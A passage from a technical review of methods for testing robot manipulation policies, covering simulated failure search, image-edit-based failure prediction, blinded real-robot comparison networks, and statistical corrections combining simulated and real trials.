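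The comparison also used a program rather than a visuomotor policy. The program planned its movements from geometry, and the simulator identified which points belonged to which object. Pfaff and colleagues did run a learned policy in the generated rooms and show it moving an apple from a bowl to a cutting board, but they report no success rate. SceneSmith is a promising source of test rooms, but its value for ranking VLAs or predicting their real failures still needs to be measured.

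### Many varied scenes or a few faithful ones

SIMPLER and PolaRiS try to make a handful of scenes match real ones. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contact-Anchored Policies* for varying the scenes instead. They write that even small differences between a simulated copy and the original can make it hard to improve a policy on the real robot by raising its score in the copy. If every episode has new objects and surfaces, a developer is also less likely to tune the policy to the peculiarities of a few scenes.

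EgoGym is a simulator for policies that receive a 3D point where the gripper should make contact, instead of a written instruction. It sacrifices visual realism for speed and variety. For picking tasks, it draws from 915 objects, with random positions, textures and extra clutter. For opening and closing tasks, it generates new doors and drawers. It runs fast enough to test a policy repeatedly during training.

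To check the simulator, an evaluator who did not know the simulated scores tested four training checkpoints of the picking policy in the real world. The study reports strong agreement between 250 real attempts and 5,000 simulated ones, though it acknowledges that the real data are limited. The success rates were also close. The final picking policy succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts and 83% of real ones on a mobile robot, while a version of π0.5 succeeded in 21% and 25%. The simulated and real scenes shared only the kind of task, so the close match may be partly luck.

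The researchers also used EgoGym to find out what to fix. A program sorted every failed attempt by what went wrong: too little lift, contact without a grasp, the wrong object, or a gripper closed on nothing. One checkpoint often grasped an object and then barely lifted it. The team traced this to training recordings in which the hand paused after grasping. Removing the motionless frames produced a better policy.

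This is good evidence that varied, plain-looking scenes can be enough to guide the development of a picking policy. It does not show that they are better than faithful ones, because Cui and colleagues did not run the same policies in a faithful copy. Varied scenes also cannot replace a faithful copy when a robot is meant for one particular kitchen. They do not replace searching either, since Q-DEG's random baselines were also varied and still missed many of the strongest policy's failures.

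### Failures that belong to the simulator

An optimiser that searches for failures will also find those caused by simulator faults, such as unstable contacts and badly rendered reflections. These false failures distort the results of a search more than those of an ordinary test. Suppose a simulator fault causes failures in 1% of scenes and a real weakness of the policy causes them in another 1%. Random testing would overstate the failure rate by one percentage point, but a search that finds both kinds equally easily would return a list in which half the failures are false.

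Some evidence suggests that false failures are uncommon in ordinary scenes. The policy failed in simulation but succeeded on the real arm in only 10 of Hickok's paired rollouts, while the reverse happened in 57. The simulator erred mainly by being too easy. For example, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it. A search in such a simulator can miss real failures, because it finds only the failures that the simulator produces. However, Hickok's layouts were not chosen by a search, so the share of false failures could be much higher among scenes that an optimiser has selected.

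Q-DEG requires at least one success in four rollouts, which removes scenes where faulty physics makes the task impossible but not scenes where a bad contact makes the gripper drop an object half the time. The surest way to check that a failure is real is to rebuild the scene and test it on a robot. Goel and colleagues did this for four shapes. All four caused real failures, three of them severe enough to meet their definition of catastrophic, but they warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks and objects.

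Zhao and colleagues did not physically rebuild any of the scenes that Q-DEG found. In 20 real trials for each combination of policy and task, they found that retraining on such scenes helped a real arm move its gripper to the right bowl. But a policy can benefit from practising in odd scenes even if the simulator partly caused the failures there. The scenes would be fairly easy to rebuild, because each is a list of positions and colours that a person could set up with a lamp, a camera stand and a tablecloth.

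### How likely is such a scene?

A search can show that a policy fails, but not how often it will. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) distinguishes tools that find failures from the much smaller number that estimate their probability. The number of failures found doesn't show how common they are, since a search might find a thousand arrangements that would never occur in a home, or just one that occurs every winter evening.

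Statisticians have a way to get from a targeted search back to a failure rate, called importance sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) sets it out for autonomous systems. In the notation used here, the tester draws N scenes from a distribution q(θ) that favours difficult conditions, while p(θ) says how often each scene really occurs. Each failure then counts in proportion to p/q:

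$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\,\mathrm{fail}_i$$

Suppose a kitchen is lit by one dim lamp 2% of the time. A tester runs 100 rollouts in dim light, of which 60 fail, and 100 in normal light, of which 2 fail. The raw failure rate is 31%. To correct for the oversampling of dim light, the tester gives each dim rollout a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each normal one a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The corrected rate is (60 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.96)/200, or about 3.2%.

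The correction depends on the 2% figure. If the family uses the dim lamp 20% of the time, the same 200 rollouts imply a failure rate of about 14%. None of the searches described here starts from a measurement of how often its conditions occur in homes. For Q-DEG, q would also be hard to work out, because the sampling distribution changes from round to round and the repair step moves objects after the draw.

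A targeted search can be designed so that its results still support an estimate of the overall failure rate. The Go2 study mixes a fixed share of other scenes into its targeted sampling, so every scene keeps some chance of selection and the weights that correct for the targeting remain valid. For a kitchen robot, those weights would also require data on how real kitchens vary. The resulting estimate would cover how often tasks fail, but not how often damage occurs.

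## Predicting failure from edited camera images

Even an efficient search runs the policy thousands of times, in a simulator that somebody has to build first. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, February 2025) proposed finding weak points without a simulator and without running the robot in the conditions being tested. Its system, RoboART, starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary rollouts. An image generator alters them, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. RoboART then measures how far the policy network's internal representation of each altered image is from its representations of ordinary images. The more images are far away, the lower the success rate it predicts.

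### From a text prompt to a predicted success rate

The tester first lists perturbations that the robot might meet where it will work. For each perturbation, Google's image generator, Imagen 3, edits a set of real first frames according to a written prompt. Much of the prompt describes what should stay the same. For instance, the prompt for a rubbish bin describes a large black bin at the edge of the mat and includes an instruction to preserve the objects, their positions and the lighting. If the robot has two cameras, the generator edits each image separately with the same prompt.

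Some edits go wrong, so the generator makes four versions of each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, compares them with the original and picks the best or rejects all four. It is given a shortened instruction because the full prompt made it reject many acceptable edits.

The policy's network then processes each edited image o, and the software records φ(o), the list of numbers that the network passes on to the part that generates movements. It compares this list with those for ordinary first frames from the training data. The anomaly score is the average cosine distance to the k most similar ordinary frames, N_k(o):

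$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(o)}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

RoboART counts an image as an anomaly if its score is above a threshold τ, which it sets by conformal prediction, a method that derives thresholds from held-out examples. The tester must already know R_nom, the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. RoboART scores n ordinary first frames that were not in the training data, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and sets τ to the score in position (n + 1)R_nom, rounded up. The score of a new ordinary image is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps around the sorted scores, so its chance of being above τ is at most 1 − R_nom, the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions.

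For a perturbation f with a set S_f of edited images, the anomaly rate and the predicted success rate are

$$\alpha_f=\frac{\left|\{o\in S_f : s(o)>\tau\}\right|}{|S_f|},\qquad \hat R_f=1-\alpha_f$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time and nine held-out frames score 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15. Since 10 × 0.6 = 6, the threshold τ is the sixth-lowest score, 0.06. An image edited to show blue light has the representation (3, 4), and its nearest ordinary frame has (4, 3). With k = 1, the image's score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which is below τ, so it is not an anomaly. If seven of ten such images score above 0.06, the anomaly rate is 70% and the predicted success rate is 30%.

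The threshold makes the predicted failure rate correct under ordinary conditions, but the method doesn't check whether the ordinary images above the threshold are the ones where the policy fails. Conformal prediction also gives no guarantee for edited images. It is therefore a hypothesis that the anomaly rate matches the failure rate under a perturbation, and this needs testing on hardware.

### Twelve perturbations on a real arm

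Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with one camera above the table and another on its wrist. They trained two policies to grasp objects, using more than 3,000 demonstrations on a pink mat under fixed lights. Both are diffusion policies, which generate movements by removing noise in steps. The plain policy generates all its movements this way. The hybrid policy can also use a motion planner to approach the object and generate detailed movements only near it. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

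The twelve perturbations were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; a black or white bin; a laptop; a candle; a person close to the table; and a different table height. RoboART scored 100 edited images for each. The researchers then set up every perturbation for real and ran each policy at least 20 times in it, for more than 500 trials in all.

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would harm one policy far more than a person standing close to the table would. The height change cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. A developer might have guessed the reverse, because the training data included objects in many positions on the table.

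Across the twelve perturbations, the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the plain policy. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the hybrid policy and 19 for the plain policy. With only twelve perturbations, the Fisher formula gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.42 to 0.94 for the hybrid policy's correlation and 0.21 to 0.91 for the plain policy's.

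Majumdar's team describes these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is true for the hybrid policy, but the plain policy's error is about twice what noise alone would produce. If a policy succeeds half the time, the rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points, and a prediction from 100 images has one of 5 points. Even a perfect method would then miss by about 10 points on average, so the hybrid policy's error could hardly have been smaller in this test.

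The results also depend on two settings, the number of neighbours k and the number of ordinary frames in the comparison set. Across the tested combinations, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. The headline results use the settings with the lowest average error for each policy. Finding the best settings for a new policy would require the hardware trials that the method is meant to avoid.

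### Real photographs did no better than edited ones

If unrealistic edits were the main source of error, the anomaly detector should predict better from real photographs. To test this, the researchers ran the detector on the real first frames from their hardware trials.

| Policy | Images per perturbation | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 100 edited | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | about 20 real | 0.6 | 0.20 |
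| Plain | 100 edited | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Plain | about 20 real | 0.8 | 0.21 |

The hybrid policy's error was larger partly because there were only a fifth as many real images. An anomaly rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points when measured on 20 images, instead of 5 points on 100, so the prediction is as noisy as the real success rate it is compared with. By the same calculation as before, a perfect detector would miss by about 13 points on average, less than the 20 observed. The rest of the error could come from the detector, chance, or the choice of settings, which differed slightly between the two tests. The rank correlations are too uncertain to show that either kind of image is better.

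The researchers also had to correct the plain policy's result manually. The standard threshold flagged most of the real images as anomalies, so they recalculated it as if the policy succeeded 80% of the time in ordinary conditions instead of 65%. They suspect 70 held-out frames were too few for a representation of more than 260,000 numbers. Without real success rates for comparison, a tester could not have told whether the threshold was too strict or the policy was fragile.

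A better comparison would use 100 real photographs of each perturbation. Taking them would require no rollouts, since a person could rearrange the table between pictures while the arm stays still.

### Unusual images and failed rollouts

An unusual image does not always lead to a failure, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out. Most of the evidence comes from detectors that monitor a robot while it works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a detector based only on unusual observations raised the alarm in 92% of failed rollouts on a sorting task, but also in 74% of successful ones. Combining it with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next actions lowered these rates to 75% and 43%. The rates do not apply directly to RoboART, because these detectors can raise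 a false alarm at many points in a rollout, whereas RoboART scores only one moment.

Some anomalies are irrelevant to the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) contrasts such anomalies, like somebody walking past in the background or stray screws on a workbench, with a dropped soldering iron or a spilt cup. Its detector passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which reduced false alarms. RoboART has no such filter and relies on the policy's own representation to ignore what does not matter, which seems to have worked for the person beside the table.

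Thresholds set in ordinary conditions can also be too strict in other conditions. This happened with the plain policy, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found the same problem on real robots with unfamiliar starting conditions, although its thresholds had worked in simulation when the camera moved.

Conversely, a policy can fail even when the camera image looks familiar. *DistAL* (2026), which uses distance from the training data as a training signal, warns that a policy could keep this distance small by staying in familiar early positions and never progressing. RoboART has the same weakness because it uses only the first frame, taken before the arm moves, and a laptop that later hides the cup from the wrist camera may hardly change that frame. It also cannot detect changes that no camera records, such as a heavier object. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge both limits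 and suggest scoring edited images from several moments in each episode.

### Weak points in the edits

Editing each camera's image separately produces scenes that could not exist. In the published examples, the bins in the overhead and wrist images do not fit together as one solid object. *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* (2026) puts the chance of getting consistent images from separate edits at essentially zero. A mismatch is itself unusual, so it could make RoboART predict failures that would not happen. Despite the mismatches, RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would cope fairly well with added objects.

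Lighting edits tint the image but leave the shadows in place, whereas a real coloured lamp would move them. The edit for table height is even cruder. The generator changes the colour of the mat, and the software then enlarges the part of the image that contains the table, as if the table were closer to the camera. Mat colour was also tested as a separate perturbation and moderately reduced performance, so the correct prediction for table height doesn't show how much the enlargement contributed.

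Tools for making consistent edits have improved since, mostly to produce training data:

- *ERMV* (2025) edits a single frame from the main camera and uses it as a visual guide for the other views and moments. A prompt such as "change background to office" leaves too much open and can produce images that conflict with the robot's movements.
- *Pose6DAug* (2026) attaches a swapped object to a 3D model and moves it with the gripper, so that its size and position agree in every view.
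- *RoboPearls* (2025) rebuilds a recorded scene by Gaussian splatting, so that a user can change individual parts of it, such as the colour of a cup. It names testing policies in closed loop as a possible use, but each scene needs its own training.

Wrist cameras remain the hardest case because they move quickly, according to *ViewDreamer* (2026), which generates matching views for several cameras.

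### Collecting data where failure was predicted

RoboART may be more useful for deciding what training data to collect than for estimating failure rates, because choosing data only requires a rough ranking of conditions. For the hybrid policy, it predicted that blue light, the changed table height and the blue mat would do the most harm. The researchers spent roughly an hour per condition recording about 100 demonstrations, then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Success in those three conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7, though a sevenfold rise is only possible from a starting rate below about 14%. Performance in ordinary conditions also improved, and success under the other lights and mat colours rose by a factor of 2 to 5 without any new data for them.

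This spillover suggests that almost any varied data might have helped. Majumdar's team did not train a comparison policy on the same amount of data from other conditions, so although the extra data helped, it is unclear whether RoboART's choice of data contributed to the gains.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tested the choice itself more closely in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, which Majumdar also co-authored. They trained policies on different amounts of data for each factor, such as lighting or table height, and extended the resulting curves to predict for which factor more demonstrations would help most. One version of the curves used measured success rates, and another used the similarity between the policy's representations of training images and of first frames from the target conditions. The images were unedited, so the study tested the similarity measure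 without the image generator.

In three simulated tasks, policies given 20 extra demonstrations chosen by similarity succeeded 63% of the time on average, compared with 61% when the demonstrations were chosen by measured success and 53% when they were spread evenly over all factors. With 100 extra demonstrations, the averages were 67%, 69% and 64%, in the same order, and on one task the even spread beat the similarity-based choice by 5 points. Choosing by similarity helped most when demonstrations were scarce. Zha's team concludes that measured success remains slightly more predictive, but it requires 10 to 20 real trials for each combination of policy and factor.

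### Keeping the edits and replacing the predictor

Later tests still edit the first frame but have mostly stopped using anomaly scores to predict failure. In Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues use a similar representation only to keep their scenes varied, and they measure failure by running the policy.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which Majumdar also co-wrote, calls RoboART's predictor a heuristic and replaces it with rollouts in a video model. It also edits images differently, using an image generator to alter only the overhead view and a version of Veo trained for the purpose to produce the other three views from it. The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the results. For their strongest policy, extra soft toys reduced success the least, a coloured cloth reduced it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up reduced it the most, both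 in the video model and on the robot. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were too low.

Rollouts also show how a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy often reached instead for a banana, which was more familiar. An anomaly score could have shown that the brush was unfamiliar, but not that the robot would reach for the wrong object.

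*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) follows a similar procedure with newer tools. It uses OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to add distracting objects to the first frames of ten tasks, with instructions not to move anything and to keep the task achievable. The policy then runs in a video world model, and a vision-language model judges the outcome.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also predicts weak points without running the robot in every condition, but it learns from failures instead of using unusual images as a proxy for them. It uses a limited number of rollouts with known outcomes to arrange conditions in a space built from images and language. A second learned program then searches this space for regions where the robot policy is likely to fail and produces a map of failure probabilities. In simulation and on a real arm, *RoboMD* found up to 23% more distinct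 weak points than vision-language models did.

Anomaly scores are faster to compute than rollouts in a video model, because a score takes one pass through part of the policy's network, while a video model has to generate every frame. A developer with thousands of edited scenes could use the scores to decide which to roll out first, as long as they also roll out some low-scoring scenes, since a policy can still fail after a familiar first frame.

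## Real trials supplemented by simulation

All the methods described so far needed real trials to show that their predictions could be trusted. Some researchers conclude that only trials on real robots establish how a policy performs, and that simulation may reduce the number of trials but cannot replace them.

### The case for real trials

A simulator's usefulness can change with the test conditions, and only real trials can reveal this. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, fine-tuned the VLA π0 to put seven objects into a box, then tested it with many other objects, both on a real arm and in a simulator. Across four starting positions, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05. Most of the original agreement arose because the fourth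 position was harder than the others in both settings. The simulator did not reproduce the smaller differences among the three easier positions, so a developer who saw only the 0.59 correlation would have trusted it too much.

Researchers typically run 20 to 40 real trials, often in one laboratory, and the results hold only for similar conditions. Distributed testing is meant to cover a wider range of conditions.

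### RoboArena's comparisons

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of test stations at seven universities, all using the DROID robot. An evaluator asks a central server for a test. The server picks two policies at random and sends only the network addresses of the computers that run them, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator chooses a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the one they prefer and explains the choice in their own words.

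To turn preferences into a ranking, many such systems use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that evaluators prefer A to B at

$$p(A\succ B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the two abilities are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%, and if A's is higher by 1, it is 73%. The software looks for the abilities that make the recorded preferences most probable. These chances depend only on the differences between abilities, so adding the same number to every ability leaves them unchanged, and you can't tell from the scores whether the best policy fails one time in ten or nine times in ten.

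The model also assumes that every comparison takes place under identical conditions, although RoboArena's evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a number of hidden task types t:

$$p(A\succ B)=\sum_{t}\nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\big[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big]$$

Here ν is the share of comparisons that belong to type t, τ is the difficulty of that type, and ψ is how much better or worse a policy does on it than its overall ability suggests. The first factor behaves like the chance that A completes the task, and the second like the chance that B fails. If both policies complete an easy type 95% of the time, the product is about 5%. If A completes a harder type 70% of the time and B 40%, the product is 42%. Tasks that nearly every policy completes or nearly every policy fails therefore give little evidence about which policy is better.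 The software estimates all these numbers from the preferences alone, without task labels.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each comparison. The 612 comparisons produced 4,284 rollouts in total, and the average progress scores gave a reference ranking. RoboArena's preferences reproduced this ranking more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Part of this advantage comes from the setup, because the comparisons used the same tasks and scenes as the reference and supplied two of every seven reference rollouts, while the conventional test used other tasks.

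In RoboArena, a specially trained evaluator first runs each new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene before it damages the robot. Only policies that pass go to the other stations, so RoboArena leaves out the policies most likely to cause harm. Atreya and colleagues add that free choice of tasks makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, which is what a stress test does.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* does not study evaluators who try to influence the results, but it reports that some teams that volunteered to assess policies often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks policies with few evaluations. Unfinished evaluations could bias a ranking if evaluators abandon the ones that are going badly for a policy they favour. Blinding should prevent this unless they can recognise the policy from the way it moves.

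### More robots, more places

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, employ up to 30 full-time operators instead of volunteers. In September and October 2026 the team ran 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents on four kinds of robot, from a low-cost arm to a walking humanoid.

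The results also suggest that findings from real trials may not generalise. In a separate part of the study, each VLA trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task before testing. The rankings on different robots, each with its own tasks, agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The rankings from the open comparisons, which allowed no such training, also poorly predicted the rankings after training. A trial on a real robot is therefore good evidence of how a policy performs on that robot, in that state of training, on similar tasks.

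None of the policies completed any of the five humanoid tasks, although partial credit gave them average progress scores of 13% to 23%.

### Simulation as a guide to which trials to run

Nguyen and colleagues also found that choosing informative pairs of policies to compare gave about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while sampling all pairs equally took about 1,000. Simulation can help choose those pairs.

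*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks policies while limiting the chance that any part of the ranking is wrong. The tester first sets the limit, and the method divides it among the pairs of policies, giving larger shares to pairs that the simulator predicts will be easy to separate. Once real trials settle one of those pairs, its share passes to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. The usual correction divides the limit equally, so with a 5% limit and seven policies, each of the 21 pairs gets 0.05/21, or about 0.24%, and needs a great deal of evidence. With *AnyRank*, the tester can check the results at any time, stop, and keep whatever part of the ranking the trials have settled.

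The simulator is used only to divide up the shares before the first real trial. A misleading simulator wastes trials but does not raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the limit. In tests that included RoboArena data, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware rollouts than earlier methods with comparable guarantees. The same study found that Bradley-Terry models tend to give a definite order even when there is too little data to support one, and that this order is often wrong. The guarantee assumes that the tasks and places in the trials are a random sample of those the tester cares about, which is difficult to arrange for private homes.

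### Correcting a simulated average

A ranking does not give a failure rate. SureSim, which Badithela and colleagues presented in 2025, estimates a policy's average real performance using prediction-powered inference. Statisticians developed this method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions, such as a small set of galaxies classified by eye and a far larger set classified by computer.

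For n scenes, the tester runs the policy both on the robot, with score Yᵢ, and in a simulated copy, with score fᵢ. For N further scenes there are only simulated scores f′ⱼ. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average. The second, called the rectifier, is the mean difference between real and simulated results on the paired rollouts. If the simulator overstates the policy's performance by 15 points on average, the rectifier subtracts those 15 points. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as both sets of scenes come from the same population.

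The uncertainty does depend on the simulator. For samples of reasonable size, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

More simulated rollouts reduce only the variance that comes from simulation. The combined estimate is more precise than one from the real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes, Y − f, varies clearly less than the real outcomes, Y.

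Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated rollouts, and the tester also runs 100 pairs of real and simulated trials, in which the simulated success rate is again 80%. The outcomes disagree in 25 pairs. The policy succeeds only in simulation in 20 of them and only in reality in 5. The rectifier, which is the mean of Y − f (the real outcome minus the simulated one), is (5 − 20)/100 = −0.15, so the estimated real success rate is 65%. The variance of Y − f is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.2275/100 + 0.16/1,000) = 0.049. The 100 real trials alone, with 65 successes, have a standard error of 0.048, so adding the 1,000 simulated rollouts makes the estimate very slightly less precise.

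In the second case, the simulated and real outcomes differ in only 9 pairs, with 7 succeeding only in simulation and 2 only in reality. The estimate is 75%, with a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.043 for the real trials alone. Reaching a standard error of 0.032 with real trials alone would take about 181 trials.

| Invented example | 25 of 100 pairs disagree | 9 of 100 pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
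| Estimated success rate | 65% | 75% |
| Standard error, real trials alone | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 0.044 | 0.030 |

The tuned correction in the last row multiplies every simulated score by a weight λ. With λ = 1 it is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

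$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

This is 0.45 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. Tuning turns the small loss in the first case into a small gain, making the 100 pairs worth about 119 real trials. However, the tester has to estimate λ from the same few pairs, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Badithela and colleagues tried a related method, control variates, which also adjusts to the measured correlation. In their test, one simulator stood in for reality, and the method's intervals appeared to miss the true average more often than they should have as the number of simulated rollouts grew.

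Even unlimited simulation has a modest effect. In the second case it would lower the plain correction's standard error from 0.032 to 0.030, because the error from the 100 pairs would remain. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) mainly criticizes such corrections because simulated data can be added quickly and cheaply, but reliability doesn't improve at the same pace. It asks whether simulators that deliberately differ from reality, which have worked well for training policies, might also be useful for evaluating them.

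### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. An off-the-shelf program made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated scenes, they started with a library of more than 2,100 ready-made 3D objects and kept only those with a counterpart among the real ones. They gave a rollout a fraction of a point for partial progress, such as a successful grasp.

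SureSim's 90% intervals contain the true average at least 90% of the time for any number of trials, whereas the standard errors above are approximations for large samples. Its method needs only the lowest and highest possible scores. The original form of prediction-powered inference computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the rectifier, then adds them. SureSim's main version combines all the scores first and computes a single interval, which takes fewer simulated rollouts to reach the same width.

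The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. Each object's real score averaged five rollouts, so 60 paired objects required 300 rollouts on the arm. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the researchers' savings measure, reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For π0 with four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. With three positions, the correlation was near zero and simulation saved no effort.

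The guarantee assumes that the library objects are a random sample from the same population as the 120 real ones, but the experiment only approximates this. If the library objects were easier to pick up, the simulated average would be too high, and the rectifier would not remove that error because it is computed only from the real objects and their copies.

A saving of a quarter is also modest given the work of scanning the background, modelling the objects and calibrating the cameras. That work makes more sense for a team that will test many versions of a policy in the same set-up, although each version needs its own pairs of real and simulated trials.

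### Why pairs disagree

Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones across tasks even when the outcomes of individual rollouts often differ. *SceneRig* (2026), a system that builds a simulated scene from a single image, reproduced 100 real rollouts by two VLAs on five tabletop tasks. Its success rates for each policy and task correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, but the simulated outcome matched the real one in only 69% of rollouts. SimFoundry, tested on the same rollouts, had a correlation of 0.84 and matched 54%. Hickok's pairs of rollouts with the low-cost arm had different outcomes about as often as SceneRig's, in 67 of 225 pairs.

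When simulated and real outcomes disagree in 31% of trials, the plain correction usually doesn't help. The variance of Y − f, the real outcome minus the simulated one, is then 0.31 minus the square of the simulator's average error, while the variance of a success-or-failure outcome is at most 0.25. Real trials alone therefore give a smaller standard error unless the simulated success rate is wrong by at least about 25 points. A simulator that ranks policies well, as a correlation of 0.92 suggests, may save no real trials for estimating how often one policy fails.

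Some of this disagreement would remain even with a perfect simulator. Many policies choose their movements partly at random, and small changes in lighting or placement can change the result. If a policy has a 70% chance of success from every starting position, both in simulation and in reality, a single simulated rollout and a single real one will disagree 42% of the time. The simulator gives the correct success rate but can't predict which real rollouts will fail.

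Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same random seed in both settings. They also replaced each simulated rollout with the average of 20, started from points within a two-centimetre square around the real position. In the 70% example, averaging would reduce the variance of Y − f from 0.42 to about 0.22, close to the 0.21 of the real outcomes alone, so the correction would be roughly neutral. It saves trials only when the simulator correctly predicts which scenes are hard for the policy, as it did with π0's fourth starting position.

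### Rare violations

The averages in these studies are mostly success or progress scores, and a policy in a home may break a safety rule far less often than it fails a task. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

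Thirty rollouts without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as about 9.5%, and 300 with a rate as high as about 1%. If a single violation occurs in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. At a rate of 1%, a household robot that did 20 tasks a day would break a rule about once every five days. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean rollouts. At the 38 seconds per rollout that Hickok measured, that is more than 300 hours on one arm, not counting the time to reset the table.

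Prediction-powered inference helps little here. Suppose 30 pairs contain no violation in either setting, and thousands of further simulated rollouts contain none either. The danger is a violation that happens on the real robot but not in the simulator, and only the 30 pairs provide evidence of how common that is. They are still consistent with a rate of up to 9.5%. Because every difference is zero, the ordinary standard error would also be zero, which would be badly misleading. SureSim's intervals do not rely on the large-sample formula, so they would avoid this false certainty, but they would stay wide.

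This leaves two ways to learn more from the same number of real trials. A tester can make an assumption about how the simulator fails, which needs separate evidence, or run the trials under conditions where violations are likely.

### A physical test site

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026), a position paper, proposes searching for robot failures in simulation. The search would start with realistic household tasks and known failures. Software would then alter details of the scene, such as the temperature of a glass, the friction of a floor, a person's distance, or what the robot touched earlier. It would keep the changes that bring a rollout closer to harm and alter those further. It would score how severe the damage is and whether the robot can still stop or recover safely. It would also score useful progress, so that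 a robot could not do well by refusing every task.

Testers would then recreate the conditions that break the robot's protection, using real robots in a controlled physical site that Tsai and colleagues call a safe robot arena. Tsai and colleagues suggest holding an annual competition there, modeled on existing robot contests. The tests would use harmless substitutes. For example, to test whether a robot carrying a full container can stop for a person, testers would use water and a padded moving obstacle, and vary the load, the floor grip and the time available. Someone would stand ready to intervene, and testers would record each intervention as a rescue, not as a success for the robot.

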